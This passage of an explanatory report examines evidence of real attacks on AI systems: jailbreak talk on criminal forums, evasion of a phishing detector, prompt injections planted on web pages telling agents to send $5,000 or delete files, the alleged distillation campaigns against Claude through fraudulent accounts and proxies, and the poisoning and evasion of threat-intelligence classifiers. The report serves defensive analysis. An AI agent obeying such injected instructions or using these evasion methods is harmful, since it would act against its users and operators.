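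Jailbreaking makes up most of what remains in the other studies. It was 12.8% of the occurrences that Dupont and colleagues coded, and theft or abuse of AI accounts was another 2.8%. Bitsight found that jailbreaking was the largest AI topic on its 16 forums and had grown by about three-quarters. Kaiser says jailbroken and stolen AI services make up most of what is on sale. Most of the people involved want to use the model against someone else.

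Forum members follow the research. On 9 July 2025, a member of the criminal forum XSS posted a link to *InfoFlood*, a jailbreaking paper that had appeared the month before. The post shows that a jailbreak paper can reach such a forum within weeks, but not that anyone there made the method work.

Hughes and colleagues looked for discussion of attacks on language models deployed by ordinary companies. They found none about practical attacks, apart from news stories and some minor talk of badly secured vibe-coded websites. The strength of this evidence depends on how many relevant threads they read. The 2,603 threads that the language model chose add little, because it had searched for vibe coding. If none of the 300 random threads concerned such an attack, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or about 980 of the 97,895 threads. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further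 discussions. If those had been chosen at random, the upper limit would fall to about 15 threads. They weren't entirely random, but the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large amount of discussion on the forums in the sample.

Some relevant activity goes by other names. Hughes and colleagues describe marketers who try to get chatbots to recommend their brands by planting material on sites the chatbots draw on. One marketer claimed to own more than 30% of the sources that a chatbot used for a niche subject. Manipulating what an AI system reads in this way is close to the attacks in the research literature, but Hughes and colleagues discuss it among money-making schemes.

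The mail company's own problem is hidden in the same way. Dupont and colleagues list spamming tools that randomise their content to defeat spam filters, and class them as criminal innovation. Such a tool is a means of evasion when it is used against a trained filter. Several products in their data have names, such as SpamGPT and InboxPrime AI, that suggest the same customers. Like the fraudsters who trade tips on selfie checks, those customers may never mention AI. The analyst would do better to ask her supplier of forum reports for posts about getting past spam filters and antivirus scanners, whether or not they use the word "AI", and to read a random sample before she looks at any total.

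## Evidence of attacks on deployed AI systems

Members of criminal forums rarely discuss attacks on AI systems, but a criminal can carry out an attack without telling anyone. Operators of AI systems are better placed to know about attacks, because the attacker's input has to reach their systems. Some operators have let researchers study their records, and others publish their own findings. The mail company's analyst can use this evidence to check whether attackers use the methods she reads about in papers.

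### How attackers evaded a phishing detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared research on attacks with what happens to real systems. Some of them worked at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, and the others at universities. The title refers to the gradient that the fast gradient sign method follows. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said the idea came from a seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

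"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" describes a search of the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The researchers then asked a security company for records from its phishing-page detector, where they found the 100 adversarial examples that NIST's taxonomy mentions.

The detector uses several image classifiers to recognise pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers reviewed screenshots of these and stopped about halfway, when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. At that rate, all 9,174 would have contained about 200. The detector was uncertain about most of the other pages because they looked unlike its training data, for instance when a brand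 had a new logo.

The attackers restyled the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On 16 pages they left the name out. Many pages combined several tricks. Such methods require no knowledge of the model, and phishers have used them for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Facebook's defence against spam shows why studying one model might not help an attacker much. It checks whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's. Models examine the post's content only after these checks, and these are the models that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer generally can't tell which check stopped him. If he sends thousands of test posts to find out, the check for automation is likely to stop those too.

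Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries. They switched to changing the pages' code by hand after seeing that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries. They finished on day 42, whereas the third-place entrant, working alone, finished on day 12. Papers often use the number of queries to measure the effort an attack takes, but here the winners made fewer queries than the third-place entrant and took longer.

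They then reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images, and only 5%, or about four papers, concerned malware, phishing or network intrusion. One paper in five ran experiments on a real system. Three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

They attribute the gap to economics. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, and blurring a logo still works. In a discussion they quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, similarly wrote that many common attacks already get past detectors, so "why prioritize this one?" He added that calculating an adversarial example is easy compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern. Building such a tool has probably become easier since 2022. AI agents that turn a jailbreak paper into working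 code in half an hour may soon do the same for evasion tools, which would weaken the economic argument.

An attacker may still get a file through the mail company's filter without computing gradients. In another case study, people with expert knowledge easily fooled malware detectors whose makers had prepared for adversarial attacks.

### Whether a lack of reports means a lack of attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the claim in their paper's title, and they ended their talk with the words "We cannot prove it (yet)". A finished phishing page seldom shows whether its maker calculated the changes or guessed them, and they write that the only way to be certain would be to ask the maker. An attacker can also do the calculation on their own computer, against a substitute model, so the target system's operator receives only the altered file.

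The stronger objection is that few operators look for such attacks or report them. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several surveys that support this. In one from 2020, most participants from 28 companies did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning. According to Raff and colleagues, only six of those companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In a 2021 survey, many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. People in this position would probably record a successful evasion as an ordinary error.

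Suppose that 20 companies suffer a gradient-based attack in a year. Each has a 10% chance of recognising it, and a company that recognises an attack has a 10% chance of publishing it. The probability that no report appears is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. A year without reports is then almost as likely with 20 attacks as with none, so it is very weak evidence that there were no attacks. If companies recognised half of the attacks and published half of those, the probability of no reports would be 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$), and a year without reports would be good evidence that attacks were rare. The real rates are unknown, but the surveys suggest that they are closer to the first example.

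Later papers add less support than their number suggests. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) repeats the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues, so counting it as a second observation would be circular reporting. Raff and colleagues also build on Apruzzese and colleagues' work, but they examined a separate set of cases. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy call white-box access to intrusion detectors highly unrealistic because outsiders can neither inspect nor query them. That is a sound reason to expect few such attacks, but it isn't evidence about what attackers have done.

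No case documented since 2025 appears to show a criminal computing gradients to attack a deployed system. Nasr and colleagues did so against Gmail's file-type detector, with Google's permission. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, they also modelled an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best.

The narrow claim about gradients has therefore held up, but cases from 2026 show that attackers are interested in AI models themselves. Attackers have planted instructions for AI agents on web pages, and companies have allegedly extracted a rival's model on a very large scale. Neither requires calculating how to fool the victim's model.

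### How much access outsiders have

Even a well-designed attack fails if the attacker can't reach the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares practitioners' reports of how much access outsiders had to their systems with what research papers assume.

Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data answered an anonymous 43-question survey. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI developers. About half had models in production, and about one in seven worked in cybersecurity. A third came from companies with fewer than 50 employees, and more than a quarter from companies with over 1,000. The questions covered the participants' backgrounds, one of their AI projects, and security. The researchers asked,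 for example, whether a third party could see the training data, submit inputs or read the model's outputs.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Participants whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model itself and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | A way to query the model | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | A way to query the model and read its outputs | 35.3% |
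| Membership inference | A way to query the model and read its outputs | 37.3% |
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor poisoning | The training data, and later a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |

A quarter of the participants left at least one of the main access questions blank, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Each attack was possible against at least one system, but white-box attacks, which are common in research papers, were possible against only about one system in 25.

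The low figure for poisoning doesn't cover every route of attack. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant malicious data before the company collected it. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned a model someone else had made, which exposes them to the malicious model files described earlier. But the amount of data an attacker could alter was often smaller than researchers assume. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 changed between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of participants drew that share of their data from public sources.

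Grosse and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the number of queries. Their comparison used two published reviews, one of black-box evasion and one of model extraction:

| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
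| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1% did not answer. Most evasion papers use 100 to 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of participants chose. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on every system that allows more, as they acknowledge for similar cases. Adding the rows shows that between 24% and 29% of participants have systems that allow such an attack, depending on where the limits in the 100-to-1,000 group lie. The better reason to study attacks that need fewer than 100 queries is that they could work on the systems of up to another 16% of participants.

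The mail company doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. Anyone can send it unlimited messages but sees only which ones bounce. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system *invisible* if it gives ordinary users little, delayed or no feedback. The company could bring its filter closer to this by accepting suspicious messages and quarantining them silently, but customers would then have to check the quarantine for legitimate messages, such as invoices.

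The survey is also limited because most participants worked for European or North American companies, all read English, and they could report only the access they knew about. Participants who knew more about security didn't have more restrictive systems. The researchers also asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread evenly around 50, so the researchers discarded the question as uninformative. This fits the objection that a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none occurred, since participants couldn't say whether they would notice one. An earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues did find practitioners who reported cases of poisoning and evasion, so some attacks occur without reaching a public database.

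### Prompt injection on the public web

Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and the survey predates the wide use of AI agents. If an agent reads web pages or email, anyone who can publish a page or send a message can give it input without needing an account or a query allowance.

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each reported prompt injections they had found on real websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google searched an archive of two to three billion pages a month, mostly blogs, forums and comment sections. Some of the hidden instructions were pranks or harmless requests, such as for an agent to write in a silly tone. Others tried to promote a site in search results, steal passwords for AI services or delete the user's files. Google counted 32% more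 malicious cases in February than in November 2025.

The article doesn't give the number of cases behind that increase, so the starting figure may have been very small. But Google repeated the same scan on several editions of the archive, which makes the trend more reliable than one based on a changing set of forums.

Forcepoint's researchers described ten prompt injections found on web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that one page contained full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, written for agents with access to a payment account. Another was meant to make a programming assistant delete files. A third contained only instructions to credit a particular person and recommend him for consulting work. The researchers searched for stock phrases used to make a model disregard its instructions,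 so they would have missed attacks worded as ordinary text.

Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint noticed the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling. The reports establish that people are trying to attack agents, but not that any agent sent the $5,000, because a scan of web pages can find malicious instructions but can't show what agents did after reading them. That evidence would have to come from the agent's user or the payment company.

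Later reports suggest the same. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. The Cambridge forum data, which end in July, contain almost no evidence of this. Forum discussion may have lagged behind the tools' development, or the toolmakers may not use these forums.

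Google scanned Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that anyone can download, according to Help Net Security. An independent group with enough computing power could have found the same injections, and could now check the 32% figure. For this attack, open sources and an operator's report contain almost the same information, because the attacker has to put the instructions where an agent can read them.

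The mail company's assistant receives its instructions through private mail, so an attack on it will not appear in any public archive. Forcepoint considers an AI low-risk if it can only summarise, and a high-impact target if it can send e-mail or make payments. Before letting the assistant reply to messages, the company could search its stored mail for text invisible to the reader, such as letters one pixel high.

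### The extraction campaigns against Claude

Model extraction leaves no such public trace. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its model Claude. The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

*Distillation* means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic calls the method legitimate. It objected because the three companies had broken its terms of service and its regional restrictions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

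| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Main evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers by agents, coding, data analysis, image understanding | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
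| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordination of tools by agents | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted a public product roadmap |

Anthropic says the companies got around the regional ban through proxy services that resell access to AI models. These services spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic blocked. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit might not have stopped the campaigns.

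Individual requests also looked harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in sync.

In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which gives a model in training worked solutions to imitate. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Developers use such grades in reinforcement learning to reward a model for good answers, so DeepSeek could have used Claude's grades for training as well as its text. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

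Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Anthropic responded to the three campaigns with new detectors, stricter checks on the kinds of account most often abused, and work on making Claude's answers less useful for training. It also shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

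In the review that Grosse and colleagues used, 30 of 40 extraction papers needed at most 100,000 queries, and even that seemed generous to the attacker. All three campaigns exceeded that number, MiniMax's by more than a hundredfold, so the survey's criticism of researchers seems less convincing. But the tasks differ, because copying a small classifier takes far fewer queries than copying the broad abilities of a language model. A provider that sells millions of answers a day also can't refuse large numbers of queries as easily as a company that runs a model for its own use.

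Anthropic was in the best position to see the exchanges, but it also competes with the three companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In the same statement, it argues that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on extraction and so should not count as evidence that export controls have failed. Its logs record Claude's outputs but can't show how much they improved another company's model. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. A small set of good examples can be valuable in training, but Anthropic doesn't show how much DeepSeek's exchanges improved its models.

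The attribution is more credible, although outsiders can't check it. Anthropic expressed high confidence and said that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own systems, but it named no partners and published no logs. Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune treats the statement as an accusation and places it in a long-running dispute over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. On the Admiralty scale, an analyst might rate the claim that the campaigns took place B2 and the claim about the companies' progress B6.

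### Whether open sources could have revealed the campaigns

An analyst without access to Anthropic's logs could have warned the company to expect large-scale extraction by competitors. Researchers had published dozens of papers showing that extraction was possible. Competitors could get the access they needed from resellers, who openly advertise commercial models, including to people whom the provider doesn't serve.

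She could hardly have known it was under way. The buyers were companies with their own engineers, who had no reason to ask for help on a criminal forum. Resellers don't name their customers in advertisements or reveal what those customers ask the model. No outside victim would have complained either, because a fraudulent account, unlike a stolen key, has no legitimate owner who would notice the bill.

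Two of the clues that Anthropic used, the profiles of Moonshot's staff and MiniMax's product roadmap, were public, but they were useful only when compared with private records. The roadmap showed when MiniMax planned to release a model, which was suspicious only because requests to Claude followed the same schedule.

After the new models were released, outsiders could have compared their answers with Claude's, much as researchers test whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises. A close resemblance would have been a reason to investigate but not proof, because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude, and any company that collects training data from the web may pick up some of it.

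### What operators can and cannot see

The extraction case shows the main strength of telemetry. An operator can link thousands of requests through payment methods, timing and network addresses that outsiders do not see. It can also count failed attacks, and so calculate what share of all inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues needed this figure for their calculation but could not get it from the public databases.

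An operator still finds only what its detectors or staff recognise, and the phishing study had the same limitation. Better detection can also look like an increase in attacks. If 1,000 attempts occur each year and a provider improves its detection rate from 30% to 60%, it will report a rise from 300 to 600 even though the number of attempts has not changed. Providers that report a trend should therefore also say whether their detection method stayed the same.

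Operators then choose what to publish. A provider gains more from describing an attack it stopped than a successful one that nobody else noticed. It may reasonably withhold details that would help attackers avoid detection, but then readers can't check its conclusions. Anthropic shared its indicators with large companies and authorities, while the mail company received only the published account. Outside attention also gives a provider more reason to write about a foreign competitor than about a dull series of password thefts, even if the thefts harm more customers.

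Providers can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Someone can test jailbreaks on a downloaded open-weight model, or develop files that evade a classifier by testing them on a copy of it, without sending a provider any requests. The provider of a commercial model may see only the final attempt, which looks like a first try that happened to work. If the three Chinese companies did extract abilities from Claude, Anthropic also can't observe how people use the resulting models. A fall in misuse on one provider's service may therefore mean that the people misusing it have moved to a model nobody monitors.

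The mail company has the same advantages and blind spots on a smaller scale. Its logs can show that a sender submitted 40 slightly different versions of one attachment, of which 39 bounced and the last got through. This would be direct evidence of trial and error against the filter, which no paper or forum could supply. To find attacks that produced no bounces, the company can keep a sample of delivered attachments for a month, with its customers' consent, and scan them again with newer signatures. An engineer can then examine how any malicious files got past the filter.

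## Automated collection and false information in the sources

The mail company's analyst cannot read every new paper, release note, database entry and forum post, so she may want a program to read some of them. A typical pipeline collects pages, removes duplicates, selects the relevant items, extracts the tools and techniques they mention, matches these to a catalogue such as ATLAS, and sends the result to an analyst. Errors at each step carry over to the next. Anyone who can post to the sources the program reads can also add false information deliberately.

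Researchers have long studied automated collection programs. Rahman, Mahdavi-Hezaveh and Williams (2021), in *What are the attackers doing now?*, reviewed 64 studies and found that almost 90% used hacker forums, threat reports, social media or news articles. They also found that clean, labelled text was hard to obtain, which makes published accuracy figures difficult to check. Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues (2023), in *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, selected 192 papers on language software that sorts, summarises, translates and links such material.

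### Collecting pages and removing copies

A crawler visits a list of sites and saves whatever is new. Like a forum scraper, it misses whatever its account can't open. It also misses sites not on the list. If it selects pages by keyword, it misses more and also brings in a lot of irrelevant text.

Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) collected research papers on threat intelligence for *A SoK for SoCs*, and their keyword searches both returned irrelevant papers and missed relevant ones. The searches gave 179 candidates from established publications, but only 27 were relevant. Most of the others mentioned threat intelligence only as motivation for different work. The researchers then followed citations to and from the 27 and found another 96 papers, many of which did not use the usual terms in their titles or abstracts. Keywords had found only 22% of the final 123 papers, even though academics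 choose their terms more carefully than forum members do.

The next program removes duplicates. Identical copies are easy to find, but rewritten versions of one press release may pass as independent items, leaving the analyst with circular reporting. If the program merges similar texts too readily, it may combine the reports of two laboratories that tested the same attack independently, and the analyst loses a real confirmation. Grouping similar items and keeping every source and date is safer, because she can then see which came first.

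### Why most flagged posts are irrelevant

A classifier then decides which posts deserve attention. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 posts are relevant, and that the classifier finds 90% of those but also flags 5% of the irrelevant ones. It flags 90 of the 100 relevant posts and 495 of the 9,900 others. The analyst receives 585 posts, of which 15% are relevant. In general, if a share $r$ of all posts is relevant, the classifier finds a share $s$ of them, and its false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of flagged posts that are relevant is

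$$\frac{rs}{rs+(1-r)f}$$

This share is called *precision*. It depends heavily on how common relevant posts are, even when the classifier stays the same:

| Relevant posts among 10,000 | Relevant posts flagged | Irrelevant posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 3,500 (35%) | 3,150 | 325 | 91% |

The last row resembles the data on which researchers test such classifiers. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) uses a public collection of 31,281 tweets, 35% of which concern security. A vendor could measure 91% precision on those tweets, and a customer using the same product on a general forum could still find most of its alerts irrelevant.

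The classifier is still useful. At two minutes a post, the analyst needs about 20 hours to read the 585 flagged posts, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. The ten relevant posts it missed are a harder problem, because they are among 9,415 rejected ones. If she reads a random sample of 200 rejected posts, she has about a four in five chance of finding none of the ten, and could easily conclude that the classifier misses nothing.

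### Extracting indicators and techniques

The next step is to turn text into records. Vasan and colleagues tested three language models on this task, using a company's raw evidence instead of finished articles. They ran malware on an isolated machine, recorded its behaviour, and asked the models to pick out the indicators of compromise. The final test used 45 of these behaviour records, in which two analysts had labelled 1,472 indicators.

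| Method | Indicators reported | Precision | Share of the 1,472 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything in the record | 16,491 | 9% | 100% |
| Report everything the malware created or changed | 3,587 | 41% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 470 | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 508 | 71% | 25% |
| GLM 5.2 | 912 | 51% | 31% |

The models tended to report file paths that looked malicious and overlook ordinary-looking ones that the malware had also changed. Vasan and colleagues emphasise precision because other companies put shared indicators on blocklists, where one mistake can block harmless files at all of them. An analyst who is only searching her own logs might prefer the second rule because it missed nothing and she can check its false hits before blocking anything.

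The models also had to name the ATT&CK techniques that the malware used in the same records. Claude Opus 4.8 found 227 of the 254 labelled techniques but added 161 that the evidence didn't support. GLM 5.2 found 186 and added 74. Sigma, a public library of detection rules, found only 37. Every model missed the same ten techniques in some records and wrongly reported them in others. The models could recall techniques from the catalogue but had trouble determining whether a particular record supported them.

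Written reports are also difficult to process automatically. In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) ran their extraction program on 105 threat reports that experts had labelled. It found 46% of the techniques, but only 19% of its 2,479 identifications were correct. It did better on attackers' broader goals, of which ATT&CK had 14 at the time. It found 74% of the goals in the reports, with 51% precision. When first sorting forum posts, an analyst can therefore rely more on the program's goal labels than on its technique labels.

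Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for ATLAS. A program using ATLAS would also have to distinguish attacks on AI from criminals' use of AI. It might, for example, file a post about chatbot-written phishing messages under an ATLAS technique only because both mention a language model.

These losses compound. If a pipeline finds 90% of the relevant posts and then 46% of the techniques in them, about 41% of the techniques reach the analyst. The 90% and 46% figures come from different material, so this is only an illustration.

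### Sharing the result

Before the company shares its findings, it has to remove details that identify its staff and customers. This is difficult because the victim's computer names look just like the attacker's. Vasan and colleagues inserted an invented victim's details into published incident reports and asked the models to remove them. When told to put privacy first, the models missed at most 3 of the 92 inserted details, but 35% of what GPT-5.5 removed didn't identify anyone. When told to keep the report useful, GPT-5.5 left 10 of the 92 in place and Claude Opus 4.8 left 8.

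In a last test, the models wrote findings in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. Every file opened correctly and contained all the techniques and indicators supplied. The models also correctly classified 19 of 21 programs as malware or legitimate tools. But they invented connections, for instance by linking a file's hash to the wrong program. GLM 5.2 stated 73 links between hashes and programs where only 38 were correct. Software that checks only the format would accept them all.

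Running the final tests cost between $75 and $207 per model at list prices. GLM 5.2 was the cheapest, and because it is an open-weight model, a company can run it on its own computers. That matters most for redaction, since sending an unredacted report to an outside provider discloses what the company wants to hide.

### Why analysts still do most of this by hand

Vasan and colleagues also surveyed 18 practitioners in five organisations about how they produce threat intelligence from their own logs. Respondents could choose several answers. Fifteen used scripts to process the data, 13 analysed it manually, five used machine learning and three used language models. Seventeen worried about exposing private information when sharing, and 13 had trouble finding relevant events among the noise.

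They wanted help with the tasks they found hardest. Fifteen saw a use for AI in filtering logs, but 16 doubted that it could do so reliably. The tests suggest that both groups were right. All five organisations had dedicated threat-intelligence teams, so the survey provides little evidence about companies where one person does this work in spare hours. It also had no questions about reading forums.

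Researchers have paid this work little attention. Of the 123 papers that Vasan and colleagues reviewed, 44 concerned the collection of attack data and 71 the use of intelligence that others had shared. Only 16 concerned producing and sharing it, and most of those dealt with standards or with the quality of intelligence already in circulation. (Eight papers belonged to two groups.)

### A program that questions forum members

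A crawler can only collect what people choose to post. Bossi and colleagues built DarkBot, which joins public forum threads under an ordinary username and asks questions. Its eleven agents run on open-weight language models. Some agents reject threads that are irrelevant or about forbidden subjects such as drugs and weapons. Others choose the ATT&CK goal most likely to draw a detailed reply, write a question about it, and rephrase it in the forum's slang. After each reply, DarkBot either asks another question or stops.

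The researchers first tested DarkBot on 100 old threads from CrimeBB, the Cambridge collection. DarkBot started with only the opening post of each thread. A language model played the other members and released one of their original replies only when DarkBot asked directly for its contents. A person then checked which techniques each conversation had revealed. DarkBot obtained 72.8% of the techniques in the full threads, compared with 51.4% for a single model given the same instructions.

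The 72.8% includes the 32.3% already in the opening posts, so the questions added about 40 percentage points. DarkBot asked 928 questions to obtain 159 new techniques, about six questions for each. Real forum members can also ignore questions or lie, which the simulated members could not do.

In a live test, the researchers posted the same 20 opening messages on Dread and on BlackHatWorld, a forum on the open web, and let DarkBot join one copy of each. After seven days, other people's messages contained 223 items of interest, such as malware or network addresses, in the threads with DarkBot and 154 in the others. The paper reports an average difference of 3.85 items per pair, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 7.38, but its totals give 3.45. DarkBot probably did increase the yield, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the researchers counted false claims the same as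 true ones.

DarkBot also joined 104 threads that other people had started. It got replies in 22 of 33 threads on BlackHatWorld but only 16 of 57 on Dread, where the discussions were more relevant. No moderator banned it, and nobody accused it of being a bot. One member told it he had tested a method of freezing security software that had become public only a month earlier. In the matched test, another described using Google's Gemini to solve audio CAPTCHAs and open GitHub accounts in bulk. The researchers reported this to Google and GitHub. Such answers are useful leads, but they are still claims by anonymous people.

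The university's ethics committee approved the study. DarkBot stayed out of private chats and of forums that require payment or an invitation, but it didn't tell people that they were talking to a program. The US Justice Department warns that asking questions on a criminal forum is riskier than reading, and this would apply to a company that copied the idea. The company's bot would also distort other people's data, because crawlers collect its questions and the replies as if they were ordinary discussion. Bots run by different companies might also end up questioning one another.

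### How an attacker can mislead the pipeline

An attacker can post a false report, flood a source with plausible posts, or write text that the classifier misreads. They can also try prompt injection if the pipeline uses language models. Bossi and colleagues tested DarkBot against 845 public jailbreak prompts. The agent that screens for such prompts caught 92.8%, and the complete system answered none of them in three test conversations. They caution that an attacker who knew the system's design might do better.

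Shafee and colleagues studied the other methods in the laboratory. Their main target was a neural network from 2020 that classifies tweets as related to security or not. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini on the same task.

For the evasion attack, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite real security tweets so that the text kept its style and some of its key words but was no longer about security. One example announces a software upgrade but is written like a vulnerability alert, with a number that resembles a CVE identifier. The specialised classifier accepted 97% of the rewritten tweets as security news, GPT-4o 75%, and GPT-5 mini 68%. Longer texts based on threat reports gave similar results. The researchers had refined their instructions until the specialised classifier accepted most of the output, so an attacker would need similar feedback from the target or from a copy of it.

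A few such posts would only waste time, but a large number could hide real warnings. If somebody added 1,000 of them to the 10,000 posts in the earlier example, a classifier that accepted 97% of the added posts would flag 1,555 posts instead of 585. Only 6% of the flagged posts would be relevant, down from 15%, and the analyst would need 52 hours to read them all.

An attacker can also flood a pipeline with reworded copies of real news. Shafee and colleagues produced ten paraphrases of each genuine security tweet, and the classifier passed 88% of the 110,740 paraphrases. It was correct to pass them because they all concerned security, so the duplicate filter would have to remove them. A filter that looks only for exact copies would miss them.

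The poisoning attack put the false tweets into the classifier's training data. Some pipelines retrain on alerts that analysts have confirmed, so if an analyst confirms a false alert, the classifier learns to accept similar ones. The researchers added 9,402 false examples over seven rounds. Recall is the share of real security tweets that the classifier found. The F1 score combines recall and precision into one number, where 1 is perfect.

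| False examples added so far | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93% | 94% | 0.93 |
| 4,500 | 90% | 91% | 0.90 |
| 7,242 | 77% | 79% | 0.78 |
| 9,402 | 49% | 69% | 0.57 |

The classifier deteriorated sharply only after thousands of false examples. By the end, nearly half of the examples labelled as security news were false. An attacker would find it hard to get that many past a real team. In the experiment, three analysts knew that the texts were fake and judged only whether they resembled security writing. Shafee and colleagues treated these judgements as confirmations of real alerts, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the result. A working analyst would ask whether the alert was true, and would probably reject a notice about an upgrade that doesn't exist.

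A false report can get past a relevance classifier without this technique. If someone invents a break-in at a well-known company, the post is still about security, so even a perfect relevance classifier should pass it. Improving these classifiers therefore doesn't protect against false reports.

### Deception outside the laboratory

According to Shafee and colleagues, criminals have repeatedly offered to sell stolen data that turned out to be invented or copied from old leaks. News sites and automated feeds repeated some of these claims before anyone had checked them, and defenders spent time on break-ins that had never happened. For example, Shafee and colleagues cite a January 2024 BleepingComputer article in which the car-rental company Europcar denied losing the data of 50 million users and said the data were fake.

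Most of these sellers presumably wanted to cheat their customers, much as sellers of criminal chatbots exaggerate their products, and misled the feeds as a side effect. Shafee and colleagues describe no confirmed cases of someone deliberately poisoning a threat-intelligence system, and write that victims rarely disclose them. Few victims would notice, since a successful false report looks like an ordinary mistake. The analyst should therefore expect false claims every week, but she has no documented reason to expect an organised attack on her classifier.

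### Checking sources, and what it costs

*Provenance*, the record of where an item came from, is the quickest thing to check. The pipeline can store the original address, the time of collection, the account's age and its posting history. If 400 similar posts come from accounts opened in the same week, an analyst can set them aside together. Automatically rejecting posts from new accounts would take even less work, but it would discard a real discovery by a first-time poster.

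A program can also compare claims with structured records, for example by checking whether a CVE number exists and belongs to the product named in the post. This takes seconds and would expose the invented upgrade notice. Shafee and colleagues propose such a fact-checker at the start of the pipeline, but they haven't built one, and they expect it to work poorly against large numbers of paraphrased true reports.

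Independent confirmation takes longer, because the analyst may have to wait for a second laboratory, a statement from the manufacturer or a test by her own engineers. An earlier study that Shafee and colleagues cite found that vulnerabilities were discussed on Twitter up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database listed them. A company that waited for the database's confirmation before acting on any claim could remain exposed for months.

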